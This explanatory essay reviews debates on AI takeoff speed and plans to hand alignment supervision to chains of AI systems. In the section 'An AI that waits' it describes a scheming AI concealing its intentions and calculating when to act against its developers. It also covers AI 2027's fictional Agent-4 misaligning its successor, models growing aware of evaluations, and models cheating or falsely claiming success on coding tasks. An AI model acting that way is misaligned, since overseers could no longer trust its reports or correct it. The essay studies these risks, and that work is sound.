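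Byrnes concedes that people rarely overlook very profitable technologies for years after they become possible. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat that appeared in 2025. He adds that the Riemann hypothesis, an unproven mathematical conjecture with a million-dollar prize, could still turn out to have a short and elegant proof. These examples are fairly weak evidence, since nobody was spending billions of dollars on improving suitcases. The cortex is a better argument, but it establishes only that a powerful algorithm exists, not that the first version to run on a computer would be cheap or that superintelligence would follow within 30 person-years.

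A detailed comment on Byrnes's post focuses on this last stretch. The commenter expects an inefficient version of the new algorithm to come first. The core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, but researchers needed years to turn it into current systems. If early brain-like systems were similarly inefficient, someone with a large data centre could use one to automate much of AI research more than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. Developers might also combine the new algorithm with language models, which would spread the gains over an even longer period.

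The commenter also reads the AlphaZero example differently, estimating that going from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power. A developer who raised computing power by 20% a round would need 19 to 32 rounds to get there, so even Byrnes's own comparison allows for many intermediate systems. Byrnes answers that progress can be slow only if some obstacle takes years to remove but doesn't stop the system from being impressive in the meantime, and he can't see what that obstacle would be. The commenter suggests it could be the algorithm's inefficiency.

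Byrnes accepts that even if one training run led all the way to superintelligence, the developer could slow it down, or stop it partway and study the result. In practice, he thinks a deliberate slowdown would need a group with a long lead over everyone else, excellent secrecy about the algorithm and a willingness to use up the lead on testing. He expects this to gain months at best. Since training would need so little hardware, he thinks tens of thousands of groups and individuals could do it once the algorithm became known.

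A partly trained system might also be hard to assess. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to keep learning after its initial training, as people do, so it might fail to understand something during a test and figure it out later. Ending the training run then wouldn't stop the system from becoming more capable. This is a serious problem for ALBA, which depends on each learner staying less capable than its supervisor. A developer could switch off further learning, but that would make the system much less useful.

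Byrnes doesn't think a few intermediate stages would make the world much safer, either. Even if AI of mediocre human ability spread around the world for five years before superintelligence arrived, he argues, the superintelligence could still crush or outbid all of it. With three or five stages, he thinks at least one step would be large enough for the newest system to overpower everything before it. His argument concerns the steps he thinks people would really take, and it is much weaker against steps as small as ALBA's.

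Byrnes's view also undermines Christiano's reply to the speed argument. Byrnes thinks that once brain-like AI was good enough to contribute to alignment research, inventing a superintelligence would be much easier for it than alignment. Little work would remain on inventing a superintelligence, he argues, while alignment would still need difficult conceptual thinking about problems nobody had met before.

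### An AI that waits

Even if capability rises gradually and developers stop to study every system, they may learn nothing from a system that behaves well only because it expects them to catch it. In his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky grants that before any AI can act while fully concealing its acts from its programmers, there will be one that can conceal only 95% of their meaning, though perhaps just two hours earlier. But he argues that the earlier AI will wait, because it doesn't want to get caught, and that the AI that strikes will be one that is very certain of complete concealment. Behaviour would then change suddenly even though the ability to hide had grown smoothly, and the earlier system would give no warning.

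A simple calculation shows what this argument needs. Let p be the chance that the AI gets away with an act, G what it gains if it does, and L what it loses if people catch it. Acting is worthwhile only if

pG > (1 − p)L

With p at 95%, acting is worthwhile if L is less than 19 times G. An AI that expects its developers to retrain or delete it if they catch it could easily judge L to be higher than that, especially if it can improve its chances by waiting. A plan with many steps is riskier. If the AI has a 95% chance of hiding each step, independently of the others, it has only a 36% chance of hiding all twenty steps of a twenty-step plan.

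However, an AI that overestimated its skill would act too soon, and one that expected its developers to replace it before its chances improved might do the same. To give no warning, the earlier system must be both patient and a good judge of its own chances, and a system of middling ability may be neither.

Yudkowsky also thinks that a weaker AI, which only partly understood its situation, would try to avoid some of the things its operators regard as bad. He expects the operators to be delighted, because they would think training was working. If they did realise what was happening and stopped, he doesn't think they would manage to align the system, and he expects somebody else to go ahead anyway.

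Christiano doesn't discuss the concealment example in the debate, but he argues more generally that if some system could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month, and would have done so first. This is a reasonable answer to a claim about what AI systems can do, but it doesn't address an AI that was able to act and chose to wait.

His 2022 essay comes closer. Christiano argues that developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, so training selects strongly against any AI that holds back. He concludes that people will have seen AI do something slightly less impressive before it can develop molecular nanotechnology. This is a good reply to the worry that AI could hide its abilities, at least those that developers are training it to show. It's a weaker reply to the concealment example, because training would also reward an AI that did its assigned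 work as well as possible while waiting for a safe moment to turn against its developers.

Christiano also thinks developers can study deception in advance, including the possibility that an AI behaves better than it otherwise would to fool them. For example, they could give a weak system what looks like an opportunity to misbehave unobserved, which would be informative as long as the system didn't recognise the test. He accepts that people who fail to solve this problem won't notice the others, but says that if they do solve it, they can then study the rest.

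If developers catch an AI misbehaving, that is evidence that AIs don't always wait until they can hide their misbehavior. But it doesn't rule out more patient systems, because those would leave nothing to find.

### The sharp left turn

In 2022, Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named a related worry the "sharp left turn". In this scenario, an AI's abilities start to carry over to many new fields at once, but the good behaviour its developers trained into it doesn't. What the developers learned from weaker systems would then stop applying when they needed it most.

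Human evolution is the main precedent for this. Natural selection shaped our ancestors' brains for tasks such as chipping stone axes and outwitting rivals, and the same kind of brain proved capable of nuclear physics. Yudkowsky relies heavily on this precedent in his debate with Christiano, arguing that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but less than a tenth of humanity's impact, so a small change in design can bring a huge range of new abilities. In 2013, he had argued that humans achieved all this without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, while an AI could use its gains to build bigger and faster versions of itself.

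Christiano considers evolution a poor model for AI training. *Takeoff speeds* argues that chimpanzees are nearly useless at human work because evolution did not select for usefulness. AI developers are trying to make useful systems, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise much more evenly. Yudkowsky agrees that progress should follow a somewhat different curve when people aim for general ability. But he thinks evolution still shows that a small change can produce a design that generalises very widely, and that AI researchers could come across such a design.

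In 2022 Christiano suggested animal breeding as a better comparison, because developers can deliberately shape what they train. He thinks that if humans had been bred to be friendly and to accept correction, they would quite likely have those traits across the whole present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, he thinks it might break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities. He also sees no need for training methods to keep working through one drastic jump from low to high intelligence, since developers can continue training as intelligence gradually increases. This approach is much like ALBA and shares its weak point, which is that the breeders have to recognise real friendliness in people who may be cleverer than they are.

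*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) describes a version of the problem that doesn't require a sudden jump in capability. It argues that however gradually AI improves, at some point it becomes powerful enough to kill everyone if it prefers to. Every earlier test is on a weaker AI, so developers have to rely on methods they have never tried on one with that power.

Christiano answered a similar argument in 2022 by separating two claims. He agrees that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical attempt, but he denies that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before it. They already have, for example, small-scale models of how alignment can fail and unmet standards for understanding an AI's inner workings. He worries that nothing forces developers to do this research, because they can probably build valuable products without solving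 alignment and carry on until it is too late.

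## The argument for passing supervision to a chain of AI systems

Some researchers accept that people would soon fall far behind the newest AI systems in a fast takeoff, but don't think the supervisor has to be a person. If each AI system supervised a successor only slightly stronger than itself, the capability gap between each supervisor and its successor could stay small, even as the gap between people and the newest system kept growing.

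ALBA already has a chain of supervisors, but they only score what the next learner does. More recent proposals would also have each AI system choose how to train its successor, run the experiments, look for faults and judge whether the result was safe to use. People might still sign off on every decision, but someone who has to approve thousands of pieces of research a day can't meaningfully supervise them.

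### Handing over the research

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, describe and criticize such a plan in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Their version is loosely based on proposals by Jan Leike, Joshua Clymer and Joe Carlsmith. Many copies of one AI agent, Agent N, work with human researchers on ways to align the next one, Agent N+1. The team then estimates the probability that Agent N+1 isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is high enough, the team deploys Agent N+1, which then helps study Agent N+2. People do a smaller share of the work each time.

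Taken to its end, this process leads to what the AI safety organisation Redwood Research calls deference. Its *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* uses the word to mean letting AI systems do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, dealing with outside threats and making strategic decisions. A developer could start with partial deference, for example by having AI do the alignment research while people stayed in charge of strategy until a later system was good enough at that too.

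Google DeepMind's safety plan relies on a similar idea for systems beyond those it covers in detail. Shah and colleagues think automated researchers may make human ones obsolete before anyone develops superintelligence. Already aligned AI systems would then design their successors and align them better than people could, a process Shah and colleagues call bootstrapping.

They add that bootstrapping works only with AI that developers have aligned, not with AI they have merely contained. Containment methods aim to stop a system from causing severe harm even if it tries to. That may be enough for writing code that people can test. But alignment research is new and hard to check, so a contained AI, which has no particular reason to try its best, could sabotage the research or simply do it badly.

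### The weakest system that can do the job

If developers are going to defer to AI, Redwood Research recommends that they use systems only slightly more capable than the minimum needed to automate safety research, put its results into practice and make strategic decisions. It suggests aiming for systems about as good as the top human experts at this work, including at judging questions where evidence is poor.

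The main reason is that weaker systems are less likely to be scheming. They are also easier to check on any given task, which should make it easier to train them to do honest work on questions that people can't fully check. If the developer trusts the wrong system, a weaker one would find it harder to seize power, although Redwood Research doesn't put much hope in recovering from that mistake.

Redwood Research mostly dismisses the argument that a stronger system is better in a fast takeoff because it would finish the safety work sooner. It expects AI at the level of top experts to run perhaps 30 times as fast as people, and it thinks the slow part will be the months that people spend preparing for the handover. If the remaining safety work would take a human team a year, an AI that works 20 times as fast would finish it in 18 days, and one that works 500 times as fast would finish it in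 less than a day. If the preparation takes three months, it would account for most of the total time in both cases.

The argument is weaker if a lot of work remains. Ten years of human research would take the slower AI six months and the faster one a week, and in a fast takeoff six months could be far too long. Redwood Research answers that the first AI can decide for itself whether to build a stronger one and defer to it. It could think about that decision for much longer than people could, and it would also be the one to judge whether its successor was trustworthy.

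The minimum may also be very high. Safety research includes problems with little data, so an AI might need to match the best human experts at learning from a few examples. An AI that could do this might become vastly superhuman in other fields just by training on more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. Then no system would be both good enough to take over safety work and still roughly human-level in everything else. To avoid this, Redwood Research wants developers to prioritize skills such as conceptual research and strategic judgement, so that AI can take over safety work before its general abilities rise much further.

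### When to hand over

To be the right choice, a handover only has to be safer than leaving people in charge, and people leak secrets, make mistakes and approve research they don't understand. On this reasoning, a developer should replace its human supervisors once an AI is better than they are at every part of the job and at least as trustworthy.

Developers can test an AI's ability fairly directly. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes and code from research projects that finished after the agents' training data ends, then comparing the agents' progress with the human team's. Trustworthiness is much harder to test because the developer needs to know what the AI will do once people can no longer correct it.

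The comparison with people can also justify some alarming decisions. If a less careful rival were about to overtake a developer, handing control to an AI with serious flaws might still look better than the alternative. Redwood Research accepts that if time were short enough, it could make sense to defer even to systems that are probably scheming. It regards a rushed handover as hugely risky and would much rather developers found ways to get more time. But it also worries that companies will delay deference while they keep building stronger systems, because handing over control sounds more frightening than another training run.

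If the handover starts well, Redwood Research tentatively gives the AI systems a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of about a month over other developers. But a good start rules out scheming, which Redwood Research mostly sets aside as a separate problem. It thinks scheming would account for most of the remaining risk for a careful developer with months of lead time, so the forecast is little help in estimating how likely a real handover is to succeed.

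### Whether trust passes along the chain

The first AI in the chain doesn't have to be perfect if it can make the next one better. Redwood Research calls the necessary starting condition the "Basin of Good Deference". An AI in this basin would notice its own faults and make successors that were better aligned, wiser and more competent. Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like this basin exists but doesn't know how hard it would be to get an AI into it.

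A simple model shows why the basin matters. Suppose every new system brings one unit of new faults, and a fraction r of its predecessor's faults also gets through to it:

faultsₙ₊₁ = r × faultsₙ + 1

If each system removes half of the faults it would otherwise pass on, r is 0.5 and the total never exceeds 2, however long the chain. If r is 1, the total grows by one unit each round and reaches 26 after the 26 rounds that ALBA would need for a hundredfold increase in steps of 20%. If old faults get slightly worse in each generation, so that r is 1.1, the total after 26 rounds is 109. Splitting a big step into small ones therefore doesn't remove the danger unless the chain also has a way to correct errors. Nobody has measured r for any real sequence of AI systems.

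Correcting errors takes effort that a developer could spend on making AI more capable. Redwood Research thinks this extra effort could be negligible or ten times what capability research requires. Redwood hopes the extra effort will shrink as AI labour becomes plentiful, because it expects work on safe deference to benefit more from extra thinking than capability research does. If the effort required stays high, the AI systems in charge will have to fall behind their rivals, persuade them to slow down, or build successors they can't vouch for.

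Gradual correction may come too late for failures that are rare and sudden. When Christiano proposed ALBA, he acknowledged that rare errors multiply up the hierarchy. Suppose an amplified supervisor consists of a thousand copies of a system that fails once in a million tasks, and that a single failure ruins the supervisor's judgement. The supervisor then fails about once in a thousand judgements. If the next learner picks up that failure rate, and a thousand copies of it form the next supervisor, that supervisor fails about 63% of the time.

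Copies can guard against this by checking one another. If each of three copies has a 1% chance of getting an answer wrong, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. But if all the copies share a tenth of their errors, the majority is wrong about 0.12% of the time, and adding more copies cannot bring the figure below 0.1%.

Supporters of the chain therefore want a diverse population of AI systems, perhaps trained on different data, so that each can notice when another starts to go wrong. In a population of identical copies, one persuasive but harmful idea could spread to every copy without any of them objecting. Diversity may be hard to achieve, though. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems doing research to make more correlated errors than human researchers do, because the systems share so much of their training and often have the same weights.

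Smaller steps also add risk because they require more handovers. If every handover carries an independent 1% risk of a disaster that nobody catches, a chain of 26 handovers has a 77% chance of avoiding one. With steps of 5%, ALBA needs 95 rounds for the same increase in capability, and at the same risk per handover its chance of avoiding disaster would be 38%. Smaller steps are therefore safer overall only if they cut the risk of each handover to about a quarter of what it was.

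The forecasting scenario *AI 2027* describes a fictional chain that fails. The company OpenBrain relies on an AI system, Agent-3, to supervise the much more capable Agent-4. Agent-3 picked up some flawed goals in training but isn't working against the company. Agent-4 is working against it, and Agent-3 can't follow Agent-4's internal reasoning. Agent-4 then sets out to align its successor, Agent-5, with itself instead of the company. A story isn't evidence that this would happen, and the gap between Agent-3 and Agent-4 is wider than supporters of small steps would accept. But the scenario illustrates how the work meant to pass good goals along the chain could pass bad ones along just as effectively.

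### What the next system inherits

An aligned system may not be able to pass its alignment to a stronger one. Some critics of ALBA conclude that it makes no sense to call a system aligned without saying how capable it is, because a reward function that suits a weak system can fail with a stronger one. If they are right, a developer who makes an aligned system more capable can't assume that it is still aligned.

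This objection is much less damaging if "aligned" means trying to do what people want. A good assistant can try to help an employer without knowing everything the employer wants, and would ask before doing something drastic. If an AI gave its successor a goal that would plainly leave people with no control over their future, it would already have stopped trying to do what they want. But this definition doesn't guarantee that an AI will keep trying to do what people want in situations unlike those in training. Nor does it settle what people want in strange circumstances, particularly when a capable AI could easily influence their answer.

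Redwood Research tries to leave such questions to people. It wants each AI to be corrigible, meaning that it follows the instructions of a designated group, is honest with them and lets them change its rules. The AI should also stop its successors from manipulating that group. But each generation of AI will have to interpret these rules again. People know roughly what it means for one person to manipulate another, but they have never had to define manipulation by a system that can predict their reaction to every sentence.

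A further difficulty arises when many AI systems work together. Yudkowsky argues in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that a system made of aligned parts can still be misaligned as a whole. He borrows the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person who knows no Chinese but follows written rules that produce sensible replies in Chinese. If one of those replies is a restaurant order, the person's own taste in food has no influence on it. Similarly, if thousands of well-meaning workers each carry out a small step in a process that none of them understands, their good intentions may have no effect on what the process does.

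Christiano replies that he thinks misalignment comes from specific pressures in how people build and train a system. He therefore wants to start with weak agents that are free of those pressures and combine them without adding new ones. He doesn't assume that good parts make a good whole, and he agrees that the plan fails if well-meaning agents end up running a harmful search process together.

To test the idea, Yudkowsky imagines workers who know only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day and stop working at the end of that day. He doubts that any number of them could invent an advanced method for training neural networks while still understanding what they were doing. Christiano thinks the disagreement is about how far thinking can be split into small pieces, and would settle it by experiment. Expert-level AI that can work on a problem for months would be in a much better position than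 Yudkowsky's workers. But passing supervision to AI could involve hundreds of thousands of copies, and it might be that none of them understands the whole project.

### Research that people can't judge

People have to train the first AI in the chain to do good alignment research. If they can't tell good research from bad, they will reward whatever they find convincing. Bowkis and colleagues point out that most nineteenth-century physicists wrongly believed in the aether, an invisible substance that was supposed to carry light waves. If those physicists had trained an AI by rating its papers, it would probably have learned to write convincing papers about the aether.

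Yudkowsky raises the same objection in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*. He expects an AI trained to win the approval of people much less intelligent than itself to find ways to exploit their weaknesses. The problem remains even if the AI has no hidden goals, because honest mistakes that persuade people earn the same reward as good research.

Bowkis and colleagues think such mistakes could ruin the plan even if no agent is scheming. They worry most about tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One such task is judging what can be inferred from an experiment about a much more powerful system. Developers can't put a possibly dangerous AI in a position to do severe harm to see how it behaves, so they have to draw conclusions from weaker models and artificial tests.

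Combining the evidence is just as hard. Suppose a team starts out thinking there is an even chance that the next agent is scheming, and ten papers each give evidence that halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten depend on the same questionable assumption, they may provide no more evidence than one paper, which would leave the chance at 33%. A team that wrongly treated the papers as independent would then badly underestimate the risk, even if each paper were honest and competent.

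Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to spot. Training removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Some mistakes may also be so unlike human ones that reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in a test's file name, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Researchers in other sciences can usually correct their errors through further experiments, but alignment researchers may discover a mistake only after a dangerous system is already in use.

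Training the first AI to imitate good researchers instead of pleasing human judges might get round the problem. Developers could begin with a system that does what a trusted researcher would do in three months, and have copies of it build and check a system that can do six months' work. After six or seven such doublings, a system would be able to do two decades of work. Each system would need to judge only whether its successor behaved the same way on slightly longer tasks. If a successor behaved well in testing but very differently on a task only a little longer, it had probably been faking, so people would mainly need to make sure the early systems weren't faking good behavior.

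Yudkowsky likes the idea of imitation, because a perfect copy of a good person would have that person's values. But he thinks imitating a person exactly is harder than outperforming them, just as it is harder to play Go exactly like a particular master than to beat him. An imperfect imitation could have harmful tendencies that no human judge would notice. Christiano agrees that perfect imitation isn't plausible. He would have a more capable AI oversee the learner, with some insight into the learner's thinking. This again depends on already having a trustworthy AI that is more capable than the learner.

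Detecting a scheming model may not be enough either. If developers train the model until it no longer shows signs of scheming, they may only teach it to hide them. They could instead discard models that show these signs and train a new one by a different method. This is much less likely to produce a model that hides its scheming, though developers who try enough methods could still end up with a scheming model that happens to pass their tests.

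A different approach is to train AI on related tasks with known answers. For example, an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might also become good at designing new ones. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that developers could rely on this, because if the existing tests don't measure honesty, predicting their results won't teach the agent to measure it. They also consider methods that break a hard judgement into easier ones, but think current versions have no good way to combine the easier judgements when their errors are related.

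### Evidence from present systems

A chain of AI supervisors needs tests whose results also apply when models aren't being tested. In September 2025, the AI testing organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental OpenAI training run. The model didn't necessarily behave worse as training went on, but its good behaviour late in the run was weaker evidence of how it would behave outside tests. This change happened within one training run, before any handover to a successor. Redwood Research's plan depends heavily on behavioural tests and assumes that developers have already dealt with this problem.

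Developers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Bowkis and colleagues say misalignment in current models is often easy to catch because the models state their intentions in this reasoning. That may change, since OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor. If reasoning becomes harder to monitor at each step of a chain, each supervisor will have less evidence about the model it oversees than the previous supervisor had.

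Today's models are also unreliable researchers when a task is too hard for them. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. Models presumably do better on tasks they can finish, but alignment research may well include problems that can't be solved in the time allowed, and an AI in charge of its successor would have to admit when it hadn't found a solution.

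The most encouraging evidence comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They had AI systems try to fix ten known faults in a model, including deception, flattery and vulnerability to prompts that get round its safety training. The AI systems proposed training methods and data, tried them out and improved them using public tests of each fault. Their best methods significantly reduced all ten faults while largely preserving the model's general abilities. On deception, according to Anthropic, the AI systems closed 85% of the gap in safety, compared with 20% for human researchers. Starting with human ideas didn't improve the AI systems' results.

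The improvements also carried over to a test that the AI researchers hadn't used, to simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. If model size were the throttle in ALBA, a 4.7-fold increase would take between eight and nine steps of 20%. So a correction developed on one model can still work on a considerably larger one, which gives some support to the idea that systems in a chain could fix faults in their successors.

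However, Chen and colleagues chose faults that researchers already knew how to measure, and the AI could track its progress by the scores. The same was true of an earlier study in which AI agents outperformed people at weak-to-strong training. A system in charge of its successor would also have to find faults that have no test yet and decide whether the evidence as a whole justified trusting the successor. Bowkis and colleagues propose a more direct trial of that ability, in which one team gets an AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them.

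## Does reducing an algorithm's resources yield a system only slightly stronger than its supervisor?

For ALBA and the chain of AI supervisors to work, a small change in a model's size, training or thinking time must make only a small change in what it can do. Researchers have tested thousands of language models at different sizes, so there is plenty of evidence on whether this holds for them.

### Four ways to weaken a model

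The most obvious resource to reduce is the number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. A developer with a new algorithm can train a small model, study it, and then train a slightly larger one, so the strong system doesn't have to exist until the developer is ready for it. The drawback is that each size requires a new training run.

Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, take much less compute to produce because one run yields many of them. They also exist before the finished model does. But the developer has to pause the run while it studies each checkpoint, or the strong system may be ready before anyone has finished examining the weak one.

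A developer can also limit how long a model thinks before it answers. But the full-strength model must already exist, and anyone who controls or steals it can remove the limit. Distillation, which trains a small model to reproduce a strong model's answers, also requires the strong model to exist first. The small model may also learn the strong model's faults before anyone has found them.

A developer that encounters a powerful new algorithm for the first time therefore has to rely on model size and checkpoints. Most of the evidence about smoothness concerns these two.

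### Predicting overall ability

Shah and colleagues base much of their case for smooth progress on work from 2024. Owen used smaller models' results to predict how models with ten times the compute would score on BIG-Bench and MMLU, two broad collections of test questions. The predictions were off by up to 20 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error rate on 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of that model's compute.

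An error of 20 points is large for a supervisor, since a developer that expected a score of 50% could get 70%. However, if compute rose by 20% at each step, as in the ALBA example, a tenfold increase would take about 13 steps, and the developer could test the model after each one.

Shah and colleagues also rely on *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024). Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 models on eight tests and looked for the weighted combination of scores that best accounted for the differences between models. This combination, the main factor, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three factors together explained about 97%. The models came from 21 families, each containing models of different sizes built to the same recipe. Within a family, every doubling of compute added roughly the same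 amount to the main factor. According to Shah and colleagues, the factor rises smoothly over a 100,000-fold increase in compute.

But the relationship between compute and ability differs between model families. Some training recipes turn compute into ability much more efficiently than others, so a developer with a new algorithm would have to train several small models to find out how fast ability rises. Model size is a poor predictor of ability across recipes. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an earlier analysis by Ilić and Gignac, who also found a general factor but could explain only 25% of its variation by model size.

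More recent work mostly supports the idea that overall scores are predictable. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They found that a simple formula fitted the results on twelve tests:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is the share of questions the model gets right (adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests), C is training compute, and A and α are constants that differ from test to test. The formula was fitted to smaller models and then used to predict Q for models with up to 6.7 times as much compute, which is about ten successive increases of 20%. The average error was two percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on a set of mathematical word problems.

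This is a big improvement on 20 points, but Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula only to models that already scored at least five points better than guessing. The formula can therefore predict how an ability will grow after it appears, but is much less useful for predicting when it will appear.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked what developers could achieve with a given amount of compute after the further training that usually follows a model's initial training. Using results from about 7,000 models, they estimated the score on each of six tests that only the top 2% of models with a given amount of compute would beat, then checked these estimates against newer models. The estimates held up well on four of the tests. In mathematics, newer models kept beating the estimate because developers had found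 ways to get more mathematical ability out of the same compute.

Zhang and colleagues also found that, before this further training, a larger model quite often scored lower than a smaller one. So compute is a better guide to what developers could get a model to do than to what it does when training first ends. A developer who used model size to limit capability would have to keep the rest of the training recipe fixed and give each weaker copy the same further training as the strong system would get. Otherwise a copy could look weak only because its training was incomplete.

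### Abilities that appear suddenly

A smooth average can hide sudden changes in particular abilities. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) compares this to the weather, since a season's average is much easier to predict than the weather on a single day. Its best-known example is three-digit addition. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, a model with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) calls an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results.

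Irregular tasks are common. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had tested and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). As models got better overall, scores on the other tasks fell, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend or suddenly improved. Gadre and colleagues had accurately predicted average performance in these same experiments, but their method could not have predicted performance on many of the individual tasks. Small details of the setup also mattered, as one test of common sense gave an erratic curve in their experiments and a smooth one in another group's, which used a different number of answer choices.

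Most of this irregularity wouldn't be a problem for a supervisor. The danger is a model that goes from failing at a task to doing it reliably in a single step. Shah and colleagues looked for such jumps and found that most reported ones were of 50 percentage points or less, with only a few from chance to above 90%. GPT-3 made one of these large jumps on a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4 made another on Hindsight Neglect, a task researchers chose because language models tend to do badly on it. In both cases, compute had risen about tenfold or more between the models compared. Nobody knows how models in between would have scored, and performance might have risen steadily if a tenfold increase had been split into 13 smaller steps.

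Some researchers doubt that the jumps are real. The main statement of this view, quoted in *Emergence* (2025), is by Schaeffer and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that sudden jumps come from the researcher's choice of score. Many tests give credit only for exact answers, so a model that gets two digits of a three-digit sum right scores the same as one that writes nonsense. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for coming close, most of the jumps turned into smooth curves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the matter as contested.

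A long task shows why both sides are partly right. Suppose it has 50 steps, the model must get every step right, and its errors are independent.

| Reliability on each step | Chance of finishing the job |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

A gradual rise in reliability on single steps, from 90% to 99%, can make a system that was useless for completing whole jobs useful. A supervisor mostly needs to know whether the system can finish the job, because a cyberattack that fails at step 30 does much less harm than one that succeeds. Shah and colleagues make a similar point against their own position. They suspect that researchers often see a jump in performance before they find a measure that shows smooth progress, which is too late for the measure to serve as a warning.

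Smaller increases in compute do reduce this kind of jump. Suppose the error rate on each step of the job is inversely proportional to compute, so that ten times the compute takes the model from 90% to 99% reliability per step. If the developer raises compute by 20% at a time, each increase raises the chance of finishing the job by at most about seven percentage points. For a 500-step job, that chance starts to rise at a higher level of compute, but no faster per 20% increase. This is also roughly the curve that Krajewski and colleagues fitted, since with a small error rate e on each of 50 steps, −log Q is close to 50e, where Q is the chance of finishing the job.

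### Abilities that depend on chance

Smaller steps would help much less if models learned some abilities all at once. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained hundreds of copies that differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order in which it sees its training data. At many sizes the copies fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that couldn't. As the models got larger, the share in the successful group rose gradually. But someone who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump in ability caused only by differences in seed.

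The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues switched to a continuous measure of error, so the scoring doesn't explain them. The researchers found the same pattern when they reset part of a half-billion-parameter language model and retrained it 80 times. Some copies scored close to zero on a multiple-choice test, while others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The low scorers had failed to learn the answer format. A model three times as large learned the format consistently from the same mix of data.

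Consecutive training checkpoints can also differ sharply in capability. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained from ten different seeds. On a simple task, continuing a repeated sequence, the probability a model gave to the right answer stayed very low for much of training and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Most of these checkpoints were less than 1% of the training run apart. The jump came at different times for different seeds and earlier on average in larger models, though some small models never showed it.

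Baherwani and colleagues traced the jumps to attention patterns, which determine what earlier text a model draws on when it predicts the next word. When they copied 16 of these patterns from the checkpoint after a jump into the one before it, the earlier model gained most of the ability, so it had evidently already learned nearly everything else it needed. A weaker copy that fails a test may therefore be very close to passing it, and one couldn't tell this from its score.

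If a single model either has an ability or lacks it entirely, increasing resources in smaller steps won't make the change any smaller. The developer could instead train several copies at each size. If models of a certain size learn an ability 30% of the time, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten copies will learn it. The developer would then find out about the ability before it became common. Small models are cheap enough to train this way.

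It isn't clear how much these results apply to the abilities that worry people. The models were tiny by current standards and the tasks were simple. Running a research project or deceiving an expert takes many skills, and if a model learns them at different times, its overall ability may improve fairly smoothly. Or a model may have all the skills except one for a long time, and become dangerous when it learns that one.

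### A copy that is level on average

Even perfectly smooth control over an algorithm's resources adjusts only one thing at a time, and ability has several dimensions. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a small number of separate skills, including mathematics, following instructions and common-sense reasoning, account for performance on many tests. The main factor that Ruan and colleagues found explained most of the differences between models but left about a fifth unexplained, so a system close to its supervisor on that factor could still outmatch the supervisor on skills the factor doesn't capture.

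The size of the problem depends on how much the copy's lead over its supervisor varies from skill to skill. Suppose the two are equal on average across 20 skills, and the copy's lead has a standard deviation of ten points. If the leads are independent and normally distributed, the largest will typically be about 19 points. The developer could reduce the copy's resources until it was no better than its supervisor at anything, but it would then be about 19 points worse on average and might not be worth using. Increasing the resources in smaller steps doesn't help, because the copy's skills are uneven from the start.

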